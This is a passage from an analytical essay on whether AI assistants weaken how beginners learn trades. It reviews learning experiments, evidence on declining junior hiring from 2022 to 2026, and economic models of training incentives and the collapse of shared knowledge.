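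The evidence usually quoted for the claim that people learn less is a survey by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. In it, 319 knowledge workers described 936 tasks, and those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But someone who trusts a tool may be right to check it less, and people are not good judges of how hard they thought. According to HR Dive (2026), 46% of Generation Z workers in another survey said that relying on AI had made them less intelligent. This shows how common the worry is, but it doesn't test whether AI had that effect.

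Lindebaum and colleagues also suggest that managers could get better by using AI to test their reasoning or look for alternatives. Managers are more likely to do this if they know they will have to answer for the decision. An independent consultant who reviewed the paper for Dunham added that a manager can be both accountable and short of time, which is probably true of most managers.

### The missing comparison with a mentor

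None of these tests covered everything a colleague passes on. The quiz on Trio mostly measured documented knowledge, though its questions about faults came closer to tacit skill. Spotting a flat adenoma on a moving image is probably a tacit skill too. But no test measured whether people knew whom to call, what had gone wrong last time, or which question to ask next.

Most of the studies also compare people who had an assistant with people who worked alone, whereas the erosion claim is about people who would otherwise have asked someone. People may learn more by working alone than by asking a helpful colleague, because a colleague can also give the answer too soon. When the senior engineer told the newcomer which setting was wrong, he took away her chance to find it in the log, as a chatbot would have. A colleague who answers in a hurry is a lot like GPT Base, while a good mentor, who asks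 what she has tried, is more like GPT Tutor.

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. In the study, 2,997 people took a short lesson on clear professional writing, then rewrote a badly written cover letter. A day later, participants revised their letters with one of three kinds of help: an AI tool that rewrote the text, comments and a rewritten version from a professional editor, or a Google search for examples and tips. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without help.

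People who had practised with AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on that last letter than those who had feedback from an editor, and 0.46 higher than the Google group. In an earlier experiment with 2,238 people, those who practised with the AI tool scored 0.38 higher than those who practised alone, though they typed only about a quarter as much. Their lead was just as large the next day. They also didn't overestimate what they had learned, so Autor's "illusion of competence" is not inevitable.

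The AI tool's lead over the editors may come partly from the scoring. The tool rewrote letters according to five principles of clear writing, and GPT-4o then marked the tests on the same five. Editors may have taught things that the marking didn't cover. When human judges chose which applicants they would interview, the two groups did equally well. Still, a tool that costs almost nothing did as well as very experienced professionals, and people in a separate survey had expected the editors to be more useful.

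Full answers helped people write letters, although they harmed students of mathematics. Lira and colleagues found that people who only looked at a letter rewritten by AI learned as much as those who practised with the tool. Readers can see what makes a letter good, such as short sentences, clear headings and nothing superfluous, but the answer to an equation doesn't show how anyone reached it. Practising alone also taught the letter writers almost nothing, because a weak letter doesn't stop working the way faulty code does. An assistant's answers should therefore teach most where the skill is visible in the finished work, and least where it lies in how people get there, as in diagnosis, negotiation and much of management.

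The editor also did only a small part of what a mentor does. She was a stranger to the participants and sent each of them comments once. They could not ask her anything or watch her work, and she had no reason to introduce them to anybody. A fair test would take new recruits in real jobs and randomly assign whole teams, because people on the same team share what they learn. In some teams the recruits would take their questions first to an assistant, in others to a named colleague, and in others to a version of the assistant built to tutor. After at least a year, everyone would work without help on a familiar problem and a new one, check an AI's answer that contained a planted error, and say whom they would go to with various questions. Researchers would also record how much of the mentors' time each approach used.

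Such a study would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.20 in the letters experiment, and more to account for the teams. Shen and Tamkin had 26 in each group. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers already have the instruments to measure how skill forms with AI. But nobody seems to have run a trial like this in a workplace, and it would be hard to find an employer willing to keep a third of its recruits from using the assistant for a year.

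### Whether a tutoring assistant would survive at work

The results from Turkey suggest that giving beginners the tutor version could help. Yao cites an experiment on writing advertisements that supports this. A language model that drafted the text lowered the quality of experts' work, while one that commented on people's own drafts improved the work of non-experts.

At work, though, somebody is usually waiting for the result. An engineer whose deployment has failed wants to know which setting is wrong, and if the company's assistant replies with a hint, she can ask a different assistant. Participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilots broke the rules to get help even though only a quiz was at stake. *When AI performs, what remains?* mentions a similar problem with tools that make people stop and think before they accept an AI's recommendation, which reduced overreliance but were less popular with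 users. People might keep using a tool for longer if it gave the answer at once and offered the explanation afterwards. The two people who worked that way with Trio got the highest scores, but the approach depends on people reading the explanation.

### Skills that people can let go

Losing a skill does not always matter, and few people regret that engineers no longer use slide rules. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz because anyone can correct syntax errors with a quick search or a question to an AI. If an assistant is always available and does a task reliably, beginners could use the hours they once spent learning that task for something more useful. This argument is stronger now than when these experiments took place, because current assistants reliably do many things that GPT-4 and GPT-4o often got wrong.

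Yao accepts that losing a routine skill looks harmless under those conditions, but argues that this no longer holds when the tool is unavailable or at its weakest. Systems crash, customers forbid AI on their premises, and a surgeon or a negotiator may have no time to consult one. How much this matters depends on the harm an interruption can do. Support agents who had followed their assistant's suggestions closely kept some of their speed when it failed, and a slow chat does little harm anyway, but a doctor who has stopped noticing adenomas may miss a cancer. The problem is also worse for someone who never learned the skill than for someone out of practice, who can usually recover it.

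Tools are often weakest on problems unlike those in their training data. In an experiment that Yao cites, when a task was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't. Such tasks are becoming rarer, and a firm could reasonably keep a few specialists for them. But those specialists would still need training, and people have usually learned to handle unusual cases by first handling many ordinary ones.

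Checking an assistant's work is the hardest skill to give up, because it depends on other skills that look dispensable. Programmers don't need to find bugs by hand if an assistant does it better, but those who have never found one will struggle to tell when the assistant is wrong. Better tools also make checking harder to practise, because they make fewer mistakes. A reviewer who checks 20 answers a day will see ten wrong ones on average if half contain a mistake. If only 1% do, she will see one every five working days, and would need planted errors to stay in practice. In the patent trial, lawyers were tested without AI on a checking task, and only those who already had at least seven years' experience clearly improved.

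## Whether fewer beginners are hired to learn, 2022 to 2026

The engineer with the failed deployment could ask a senior colleague for help because her company had hired her. If an assistant can write the routine code and tests, the company may never advertise the job. The assistant then does the work the senior would have needed a junior for, instead of answering the junior's questions. The surgical robot similarly did work that surgeons had needed trainees for, though the trainees could still watch.

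This loss is also harder to notice because surveys of help-seeking and experiments on learning include only people who already have somewhere to work or study. If a company hired half as many juniors, each of them might still ask as many questions as before.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed full-time staff at a fixed set of firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, until June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how easily a language model could automate their tasks. (Brynjolfsson also led the study of support agents, with different co-authors.)

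From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in the exposed occupations, there were now 89, where there would have been 110 if employment had kept pace with the other occupations. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, which suggests that overall demand for those occupations had not collapsed.

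Employers were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, but not where they mostly used it to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted occupations by the kind of knowledge they require. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced people grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The first pattern overlaps heavily with education and is no longer significant after controlling for the share of graduates, but the second remains. Fortune (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study found rising returns to experience in AI-exposed occupations. Experience may therefore be becoming more valuable while the jobs in which people acquire it become scarcer.

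ADP's clients are not typical of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only two in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the two gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau paper that uses employers' administrative records, found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over ten quarters.

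### Firms that recruited people to bring in AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). For the May 2026 version, they used LinkedIn career records and job adverts from about 281,000 American firms, up to early 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms had done so, but these were large and accounted for 16% of employment.

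Junior employment at firms that adopted AI followed the same trend as at other firms from 2015 to 2022, then fell by about 9% relative to those firms in six quarters. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing as before. Junior employment also fell by about 9% relative to senior employment within the same firm, so poor business at the adopters can't fully explain the decline.

AI adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than expected, which accounts for most of the decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a drop of about 80%, but they divide by an average of five junior hires that seems to cover all firms, most of them much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so their junior hiring probably fell by closer to 25%.

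At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI could do also became rarer in adverts for junior jobs, but not in adverts for senior ones. Tasks that had belonged mainly to seniors did not move into junior adverts. This is some evidence against the idea that AI lets beginners start on harder work sooner, although adverts are an imperfect guide to what people end up doing.

Junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, which is surprisingly early because ChatGPT still made frequent mistakes then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon. If the firms expected too much, the decline could be temporary, but that looks less likely now that AI can do far more of the work. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports that, after adjustment for events at each firm, the decline in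 the payroll data became statistically detectable only in 2024.

### The same decline without the same culprit

Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check whether employers that had adopted AI were responsible. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, law and customer support, and linked the answers to official employment records up to December 2024.

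Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not reduced their share of early-career workers any more than other workplaces had. The estimates rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so the largest effect consistent with the data would lower the overall share by 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The share fell by about 0.6 points, so employers' encouragement could explain at most about a quarter of the fall.

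This is good evidence that the way most Danish employers used chatbots by 2024 did little harm to junior hiring. It doesn't necessarily contradict the American result, because encouraging people to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than recruiting someone to build AI into the firm's work. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, which makes any effect of encouragement harder to detect. A firm might also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to replace them, without encouraging anyone to use it. The records also end before AI agents could take on much of a junior's job.

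### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

Interest rates in the United States began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and many companies had expanded quickly during the pandemic. Either could have reduced junior hiring even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some rival explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows how much employment of people aged 22 to 25 changed in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth.

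| What they allowed for | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% |
| Remote work | −15% |
| Share of graduates | −9% |
| All three | −8% |

The last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Education makes the most difference, but its effect is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or AI may be replacing the codified knowledge they learned at university. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be behind the weak job market, because unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees.

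Interest rates make no difference in the table, but the measure relies on how occupations responded before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. *You're (not) Hired* attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment to monetary policy. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

The pandemic boom explains less of the recent fall in young workers' employment than of the whole rise and fall. In AI-exposed occupations, their employment rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. Leaving out technology firms changed the results only slightly, so a correction after tech companies overhired in 2021 can't fully explain the fall. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also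 found signs that the job market had tightened for people early in their careers more generally, including those whose work was not exposed to AI.

A study by Iscenko and Curto Millet, cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), found that adverts for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, which is harder to reconcile with a bias against juniors. A general slowdown in hiring can still quickly reduce the number of workers aged 22 to 25 while hardly changing the number in their forties, because everyone in the younger group leaves it within four years and employers have to keep hiring to replace them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, since they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which people often start younger.

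### Remote work and the cost of teaching

Remote work may be the strongest rival explanation, because it spread through largely the same occupations as AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When analysed separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires going to juniors. When they were analysed together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The estimates imply that by 2025, about one in 20 financial analyst hires had shifted from a junior to a senior worker, relative to hires of carpenters.

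Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result from payroll data. They followed the same method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. Employment of young workers also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams used different data sources and defined juniors differently, and neither can claim to have cleanly separated the causes.

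*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026), by the same team as the study of engineers' seating, estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24. Much of that period came before AI was in wide use. The company the team studied hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After reopening, it resumed hiring beginners for teams that sat together, but still preferred experienced people for teams spread across several places.

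If junior hiring has fallen mainly because of remote work, weaker knowledge networks are already reducing it, because employers avoid hiring beginners whom nobody can easily teach. An AI assistant that taught remote beginners well might make them worth hiring again, but one that reduced contact in the office could make beginners there less attractive to employers too. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

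The widening gap in 2026 makes it more likely that AI's role is growing. But the Danish records stop in 2024, and the career records and job adverts in the American and international studies stop in 2025. The evidence for the period when AI became much more capable therefore comes largely from one payroll company's clients.

### Where the missing beginners went

No published data seem to follow the beginners these employers didn't hire or show whom they now work under. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the ADP data fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. In the least exposed occupations, men mostly do manual work and women mostly work in cleaning and healthcare. Some people who would have become junior analysts may have taken such jobs, where colleagues can teach them a different trade, but the totals don't show whether they did.

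*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether fewer beginners are hired, by matching monthly survey records up to September 2026. The rate at which young people without a job moved into exposed occupations had hardly changed since 2022 relative to the rate for people aged 30 to 49. However, the margin of error is wide enough to allow a fall of more than a quarter.

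There is also no clear sign that graduates have been pushed into jobs that don't need a degree. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure that 42% of recent graduates were in such jobs in the second quarter of 2026, but EPI found that such work was more common among young graduates in 2017. Graduates who apply for entry-level jobs do compete with experienced workers. In May 2026, people with at least ten years' experience submitted 30% of applications for these jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, so a job advertised as entry-level may not go to a beginner.

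Chatbots may be helping some newcomers enter occupations. Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people do work for which they lack the usual expertise, though people who have just changed jobs may simply find chatbots more useful.

### What a count of jobs leaves out

A 19% shortfall in places would leave total learning unchanged if each remaining beginner learned about 23% more (1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.23). This is possible, because US firms that adopted AI kept adding seniors while cutting back on juniors, which left more seniors for each junior. But those seniors may spend their time checking AI's work instead of the juniors' work. The tasks that disappeared from junior job adverts may have been drudgery, or the ones that taught beginners most.

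Hiring could also recover without beginners learning what they used to. A firm might hire as many graduates as in 2022 but have them spend all day approving an AI assistant's output. What they learned would depend largely on how they used the assistant and how good their mentors were, and payroll records don't show either. Those records could show how many experienced colleagues each beginner has, but not whether any of them would think to warn her about a problem with, say, the billing run.

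## Economic models of long-run loss, 2000 to 2026

It is too early to observe whether learning a trade with an AI assistant will produce worse experts, or fewer of them. Economists have instead made assumptions about how people learn and how firms hire, and modeled what would follow over several generations. These models do not estimate what has happened, but they show what would have to be true for a loss of expertise to last. In some of them, many conditions would have to hold.

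### Cheaper questions, less learning

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model of a firm that routes problems according to how common they are. A worker learns to solve the common ones and takes the rest to an expert, who does no routine work and spends the day answering questions. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, describing his own job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

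The worker has to decide which kinds of problems to learn to solve. Suppose learning one kind takes her two hours, and asking the expert takes 20 minutes of their combined time. She should learn any kind that comes up more than six times a year. If the firm brings in an assistant that answers in two minutes, she should learn only those that come up more than 60 times a year. She stops learning the kinds that fall between those two thresholds, and the firm gets more done as a result.

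This loss doesn't depend on AI, since cheap telephone calls would have a similar effect. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, applied the idea to a whole economy. They found that less skilled workers learn and earn relatively less when they can rely on experts than when everyone works alone. They also found that making learning easier and making communication easier have opposite effects on wages.

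An assistant can reduce both the time it takes to get an answer and the time it takes to understand one. If it explained problems so well that the worker could learn to solve one in 12 minutes, she would again learn everything that came up more than six times a year. She learns less only if the assistant reduces the time to get an answer by a larger proportion than the time to understand it. The plain chatbot in the Turkish school had this effect, and the tutor version largely avoided it.

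In Garicano's original model, workers' lost learning does no lasting harm because experts learn to solve rare problems directly, without first solving the common ones. In most trades, though, experts start out as workers who ask others for help.

### When the expert is a machine

Ide and Talamàs add AI to this kind of firm. In their model, people differ in how much they know, while all AI agents know the same amount. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource. The results depend on how much the AI knows and whether it can work by itself.

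If AI can work by itself and matches today's experts in knowledge, the least knowledgeable workers ask it for help instead of asking people. The weaker experts lose their role as advisers and return to routine work. The least knowledgeable workers still gain, because help is now cheap, and so do the most knowledgeable, who use AI for routine work.

If the AI knows only as much as today's ordinary workers, the best experts turn to helping AI agents with the problems they can't solve. The least knowledgeable people lose because they have to get help from weaker experts and compete with AI for routine work. Something similar may have happened in investment banking. Ide and Talamàs cite research which found that junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had once involved the analysts. They also cite contrary evidence from a 2022 survey of lawyers working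 on mergers, which found that automated document review had let juniors move on to legal analysis and dealing with clients.

An AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. The assistant that helped weak customer-support agents so much only gave advice. The model implies that as AI agents take over whole tasks, more of the gains will go to experts, so those early results may not be a good guide to what beginners can expect now. Total output is higher when AI can also do the work, so a government that limited it to advice would give up some output for more equal pay.

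Ide and Talamàs also point out that AI stores the tacit knowledge it picks up in a form that machines can use but people can't read. A firm could therefore use its best expert's methods everywhere without any beginner learning them. However, each person's knowledge is fixed in their model, so sending every question to an AI can't leave the next generation worse off.

### Learning from a weaker expert

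Ide's own model, which the first section drew on, adds the next generation. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert oversees a fixed set of N tasks. Machines do I of them, and novices do the remaining N − I, with one novice per task. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with the same skill as that expert.

Garicano's and Ide's models both assume the value of the most important quantity, which is *r*, the worth of a routine exchange in the first section's worked example. In Garicano's model, workers learn nothing from an expert's answer, so *r* is zero. In Ide's, novices learn everything by working near experts, and the main version of the model treats routine work as just as instructive as any other work.

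Growth in this model comes from copying the best people. Take 1,000 experts and 1,000 novices, and suppose each expert needs 1.7 novices to produce anything. There are enough novices for only 588 experts, and the best 588 get them. The other 412 teach nobody, so their weaker methods disappear. The next generation of 1,000 has learned only from the top 588, and the same selection happens again. In the long run, output grows in each generation by the factor

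(N − I)<sup>θ</sup>

where θ measures how thick the top tail of skill is. With a higher θ, outstanding experts are less rare. At 0.5, the value in Ide's figures, a quarter of experts are at least twice as skilled as the weakest one.

If AI takes over some of the novices' tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. The table uses θ = 0.5 and ten-year generations.

| Novices per expert | Experts who teach, out of 1,000 | Growth per generation | Growth per year |
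|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 588 | 30% | 2.7% |
| 1.5 | 667 | 22% | 2.0% |
| 1.2 | 833 | 10% | 0.9% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Ide chose 1.7 and 1.2 to draw a graph, and the middle row shows the result of the same formula for a milder change.

Every novice still has a job in all three rows. When the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.5, the best 588 experts have room for only 882 novices. The other 118 novices go to experts who would previously have taught nobody, learn weaker methods, and later pass them on. Counts of entry-level jobs, like those in the payroll data, would not show this loss. Ide mentions anecdotal press reports of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

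The damage takes a long time to appear because automation raises output at first. Suppose machines are twice as productive as novices at the tasks they take over. Going from 1.7 novices to 1.5 then changes output after *t* generations, compared with no automation, by the factor

1.15 × 1.06 × 0.94<sup>t</sup>

The factor of 1.15 comes from machines outperforming novices, and the factor of 1.06 from the extra experts who can now find novices and start producing. The last term is the loss from good methods spreading more slowly. Output starts 22% higher than it would otherwise have been. The lead shrinks to 15%, 8% and 1% over the next three generations, and in the fourth, 40 years on, output is 5% lower.

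Firms may automate novices' work even when the total loss exceeds the gain, because novices can't pay enough to prevent it. A novice can't borrow against the tacit skill she would gain, because a lender can't repossess it, so all she can offer a good expert in return for training is cheap labour. Junior investment bankers who work 100-hour weeks are arguably doing this. But wages can't fall below zero, so the top experts still have far more applicants than places. McKinsey accepts 0.6% of applicants and Boston Consulting Group 1%. When a top expert automates a novice's place, he considers the labour he loses but not the much larger income that she, and those she would later have taught, would have earned. In the model, automation therefore lowers overall welfare if people give enough weight to the future.

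### Whether the best experts could teach more people

This result could reverse if automation saved experts enough time to run more projects. If each project needed 1.5 novices instead of 1.7, an expert would have to run 13% more projects to teach as many people as before. If she ran 20% more, she would teach 1.8 novices, and growth would rise to 34% a generation.

Ide shows that if an expert's total supervision time is the sum of the time she spends on each task, she can gain at most 13%, and only if the machines need no supervision. A larger gain requires that automating some tasks also make the others quicker to supervise. Ide argues that the decline in junior hiring fits displacement better than this scale effect, perhaps because AI so far has been only slightly better than novices and has saved little time. That explanation fits the AI models of 2023 better than those of late 2026.

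New technology can also create work for novices. Spreadsheets automated arithmetic that clerks had done, but they also created work cleaning data and checking complicated formulas, much of which went to junior analysts. In the model, technology that creates enough valuable new tasks for novices immediately raises output and also speeds up growth.

There is reasonable evidence that early placements matter. Ide cites research showing that new economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and produced less research for years afterwards. In Spain, young people whose first employer was a large firm later earned more, apparently in part because they learned more there.

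The model's account of teaching is much less realistic. It assumes that a novice learns as much from an expert with ten novices as from an expert with one. In practice an expert's attention is limited, so an expert with fewer novices might teach each of them better, and Ide allows for this in an extension. Novices in the main version also can't learn from an assistant, although the letter writers who practised with an AI tool did learn from it. The model's only source of growth is copying good experts. Real economies also grow through research and better machines, so the drop in growth from 2.7% to 2.0% a year is not a forecast for any real economy.

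### What a trainee can still offer

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, look more closely at the bargain between one expert and one beginner. The beginner has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, because she is free to leave, so the firm has to get its return on training her while she still works there.

Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published by Silicon Continent, explains why firms fund training through the work trainees do. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that an employer won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trainee once she has them. Law firms got round this by charging clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, the kind of work AI now does at very little cost. "The currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing," Luis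 Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

But AI also makes fully trained people more productive. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects using the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate, who may use AI, divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. An earlier version of the paper divides by what AI produces alone, which is nearly the same. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI.

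A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. Let a fully trained person produce 100 a year. During training, the firm keeps everything the trainee produces. She could leave at any time and earn what she can already produce, so the firm must always have enough left to teach her to make staying worthwhile. Let *d* be the discount rate, which measures how fast money loses value to people as they wait for it. With *s* years of training left, she stays only if her current output is no more than 100*e*<sup>−ds</sup>. The firm therefore lets her output grow at the rate *d* until it reaches 100.

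The firm also chooses how much to teach her at the start. If it teaches her very little, she stays for a long time but produces hardly anything for years, while if it teaches her nearly everything, she is productive but soon leaves. Training that lasts *T* years is worth 100*Te*<sup>−dT</sup> to the firm. This is highest when *T* is 1/*d*, which is ten years at a discount rate of 10%, and she then starts at 100/*e*, or about 37.

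A trainee who starts at 37 is still useful if AI alone produces 20, so nothing changes. But if AI alone produces 50, nobody needs a trainee who produces 37, so the firm has to train her to produce 50 straight away. That leaves it with less knowledge to exchange for her labour.

| Output of AI alone | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's profit from training, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
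| 20 | 5 | 10 years | No change |
| 50 | 2 | 6.9 years | −6% |
| 80 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | −51% |
| 90 | 1.11 | 1.1 years | −74% |

In this version, the harm begins at a ratio of *e* and stays small until AI nearly matches a trained person. Training can still be profitable when the ratio is below *e*. Suppose AI produces 80 alone but doubles a trained person's output to 200. The ratio is 2.5, which is below *e*, yet training is almost twice as profitable as it was before AI. Rayo calls this "a race between the two" effects.

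According to Kellogg Insight, a firm would have to track what a highly trained person produces with AI and what AI produces by itself to find its own ratio. Few firms could separate the two easily, because lawyers and engineers work in teams. The ratio also leaves out reasons for teaching other than profit. The laser builders' hosts and the Xerox technicians helped people partly out of friendship or for their reputations.

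When the ratio is close to one, society loses less by not training people, since AI does most of what they would have done. But Rayo worries that if training stopped across the workforce, "we start losing knowledge", because nobody would be left to add what AI can't do alone. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some years after they qualify, or governments could subsidise training. Rayo prefers that universities teach broad principles, so that graduates start out more useful than AI alone. That assumes universities can raise the level of their graduates as fast as AI improves.

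### Knowledge as a by-product

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the loss of general knowledge that a whole community shares, such as how a disease works or how a programming library behaves. Much of this knowledge is codified, and the loss can occur without masters or apprentices.

Each person in the model has a task that needs two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to understand both the disease and the particular patient, and knowing the patient's details is useless without understanding the disease. The doctor chooses how much effort to put into learning, and the same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. She benefits only from what she learns about her patient, while her small contribution to general knowledge helps everyone who comes later. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare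 bug to get her own system running again. Writing up the cause on Stack Overflow would help many others but benefit her very little.

The community's stock of general knowledge, X, then changes from one period to the next:

X′ = [Σ² + (X + λGe)<sup>−1</sup>]<sup>−1</sup>

Here *e* is each person's effort, G is the size of the group that shares what it learns, and λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces. X is the stock of general knowledge, measured as precision, which is one divided by the variance of beliefs about the true state of the world. People's efforts first add λGe to X. The world then changes, which adds Σ² to the variance and makes some of the old knowledge out of date.

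Suppose the stock of knowledge, X, is 1 and Σ² is 0.25. If the doctors contribute a third of a unit, the stock rises to 1.33 and then falls back to 1, so it holds steady. An assistant that gives good advice about each patient leaves doctors with less reason to study. If their contribution drops to 0.1, the stock falls to 0.86 in the next period, and would eventually settle at about 0.58 if effort then stayed the same. But details about a patient are less useful to a doctor who understands the disease less well, so effort falls again and the stock falls further.

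### When knowledge would collapse

Whether this spiral can continue to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. In the model, the disutility of effort e is e<sup>α</sup>/α, and the critical value of α is 1.25, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. At lower values of α, people respond even more strongly, and collapse becomes a stable outcome from which the community can't recover by itself.

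The threshold depends on whether people choose enough effort to maintain the stock of knowledge, X, when little is left. The effort needed is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, which makes the effort people choose proportional to X<sup>1/(2(α−1))</sup>. If the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With α at 1.5, people halve their effort, which is more than enough for the stock to recover. With α at 1.1, they cut it to one thirty-second, and the stock keeps shrinking.

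Even when α is below 1.25, knowledge can survive if the community starts with plenty of it and the assistant is not too accurate. Beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses however much people knew at the start. The change is abrupt because the stable high level of knowledge disappears instead of falling gradually to zero. When α is above 1.25, this collapse does not occur, but more accurate advice still leaves the community with less general knowledge.

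Four per cent is a very strong response, since economists usually find that people change their working hours by less than 1% when their pay changes by 1%. Effort to learn may respond more, because it takes only a moment to ask an assistant instead. But many professions require a minimum of learning. Acemoglu and colleagues note that years of compulsory medical training would make doctors' effort less responsive and the trap less likely.

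### The case for less accurate advice

Because highly accurate advice causes the harm, Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting its accuracy. A regulator would add random noise to an assistant's advice about individual cases. If general knowledge had fallen too far, the regulator would first suppress that advice entirely, so that people had to learn for themselves. Once general knowledge had recovered, the regulator would allow advice again, up to the accuracy that gives the highest long-run welfare.

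The proposal would be harder to justify in a hospital than in the model. The model measures a policy by average welfare over an infinite future, so the result ignores any harm that patients could suffer during a finite period of worse advice. A regulator would also have to stop people from using a more accurate assistant from another country.

A much less painful option in the model is to raise G, so that more people share what they find out. This always increases both general knowledge and welfare. But in large groups, each doubling of G adds only a fixed amount to the accuracy that the community can withstand.

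### Experts whose job is to teach everyone

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same. Each person lives for one period and learns only for her own benefit, so no older expert has the job of maintaining what the community knows. Robbins compares such experts to grandmothers, who in every human population studied have kept working after their childbearing years and helped the young survive. A senior doctor doesn't write treatment guidelines to solve a case of her own, so an assistant that solves cases shouldn't discourage her from writing them.

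Adding such people to the model removes its most alarming result, the fall of knowledge to zero, although knowledge can still decline. If they contribute an amount *s* in every period, the stock grows by λGe + s before the world changes. With the numbers used above, senior experts who contributed a third of a unit each period could keep X at 1 even if everyone else stopped learning.

However, the objection works only if new experts keep replacing those who retire. Ide's model and Garicano and Rayo's model are about whether that will happen. Senior people may also be less indifferent to AI than Robbins assumes. On Stack Overflow, contributors with high reputations appear to have withdrawn too.

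Another objection is that the basic model assumes AI only advises people about their own cases and adds no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in two extensions. In the first, AI also helps people pool what they know. General knowledge still dwindles as AI becomes more accurate, unless the pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort. In the second, AI produces new knowledge itself. Like Robbins's experts, this keeps general knowledge from falling to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce new knowledge mainly where a computer can check the answer, as in games, algorithms and formal proofs. The basic model already describes AI poorly in those fields.

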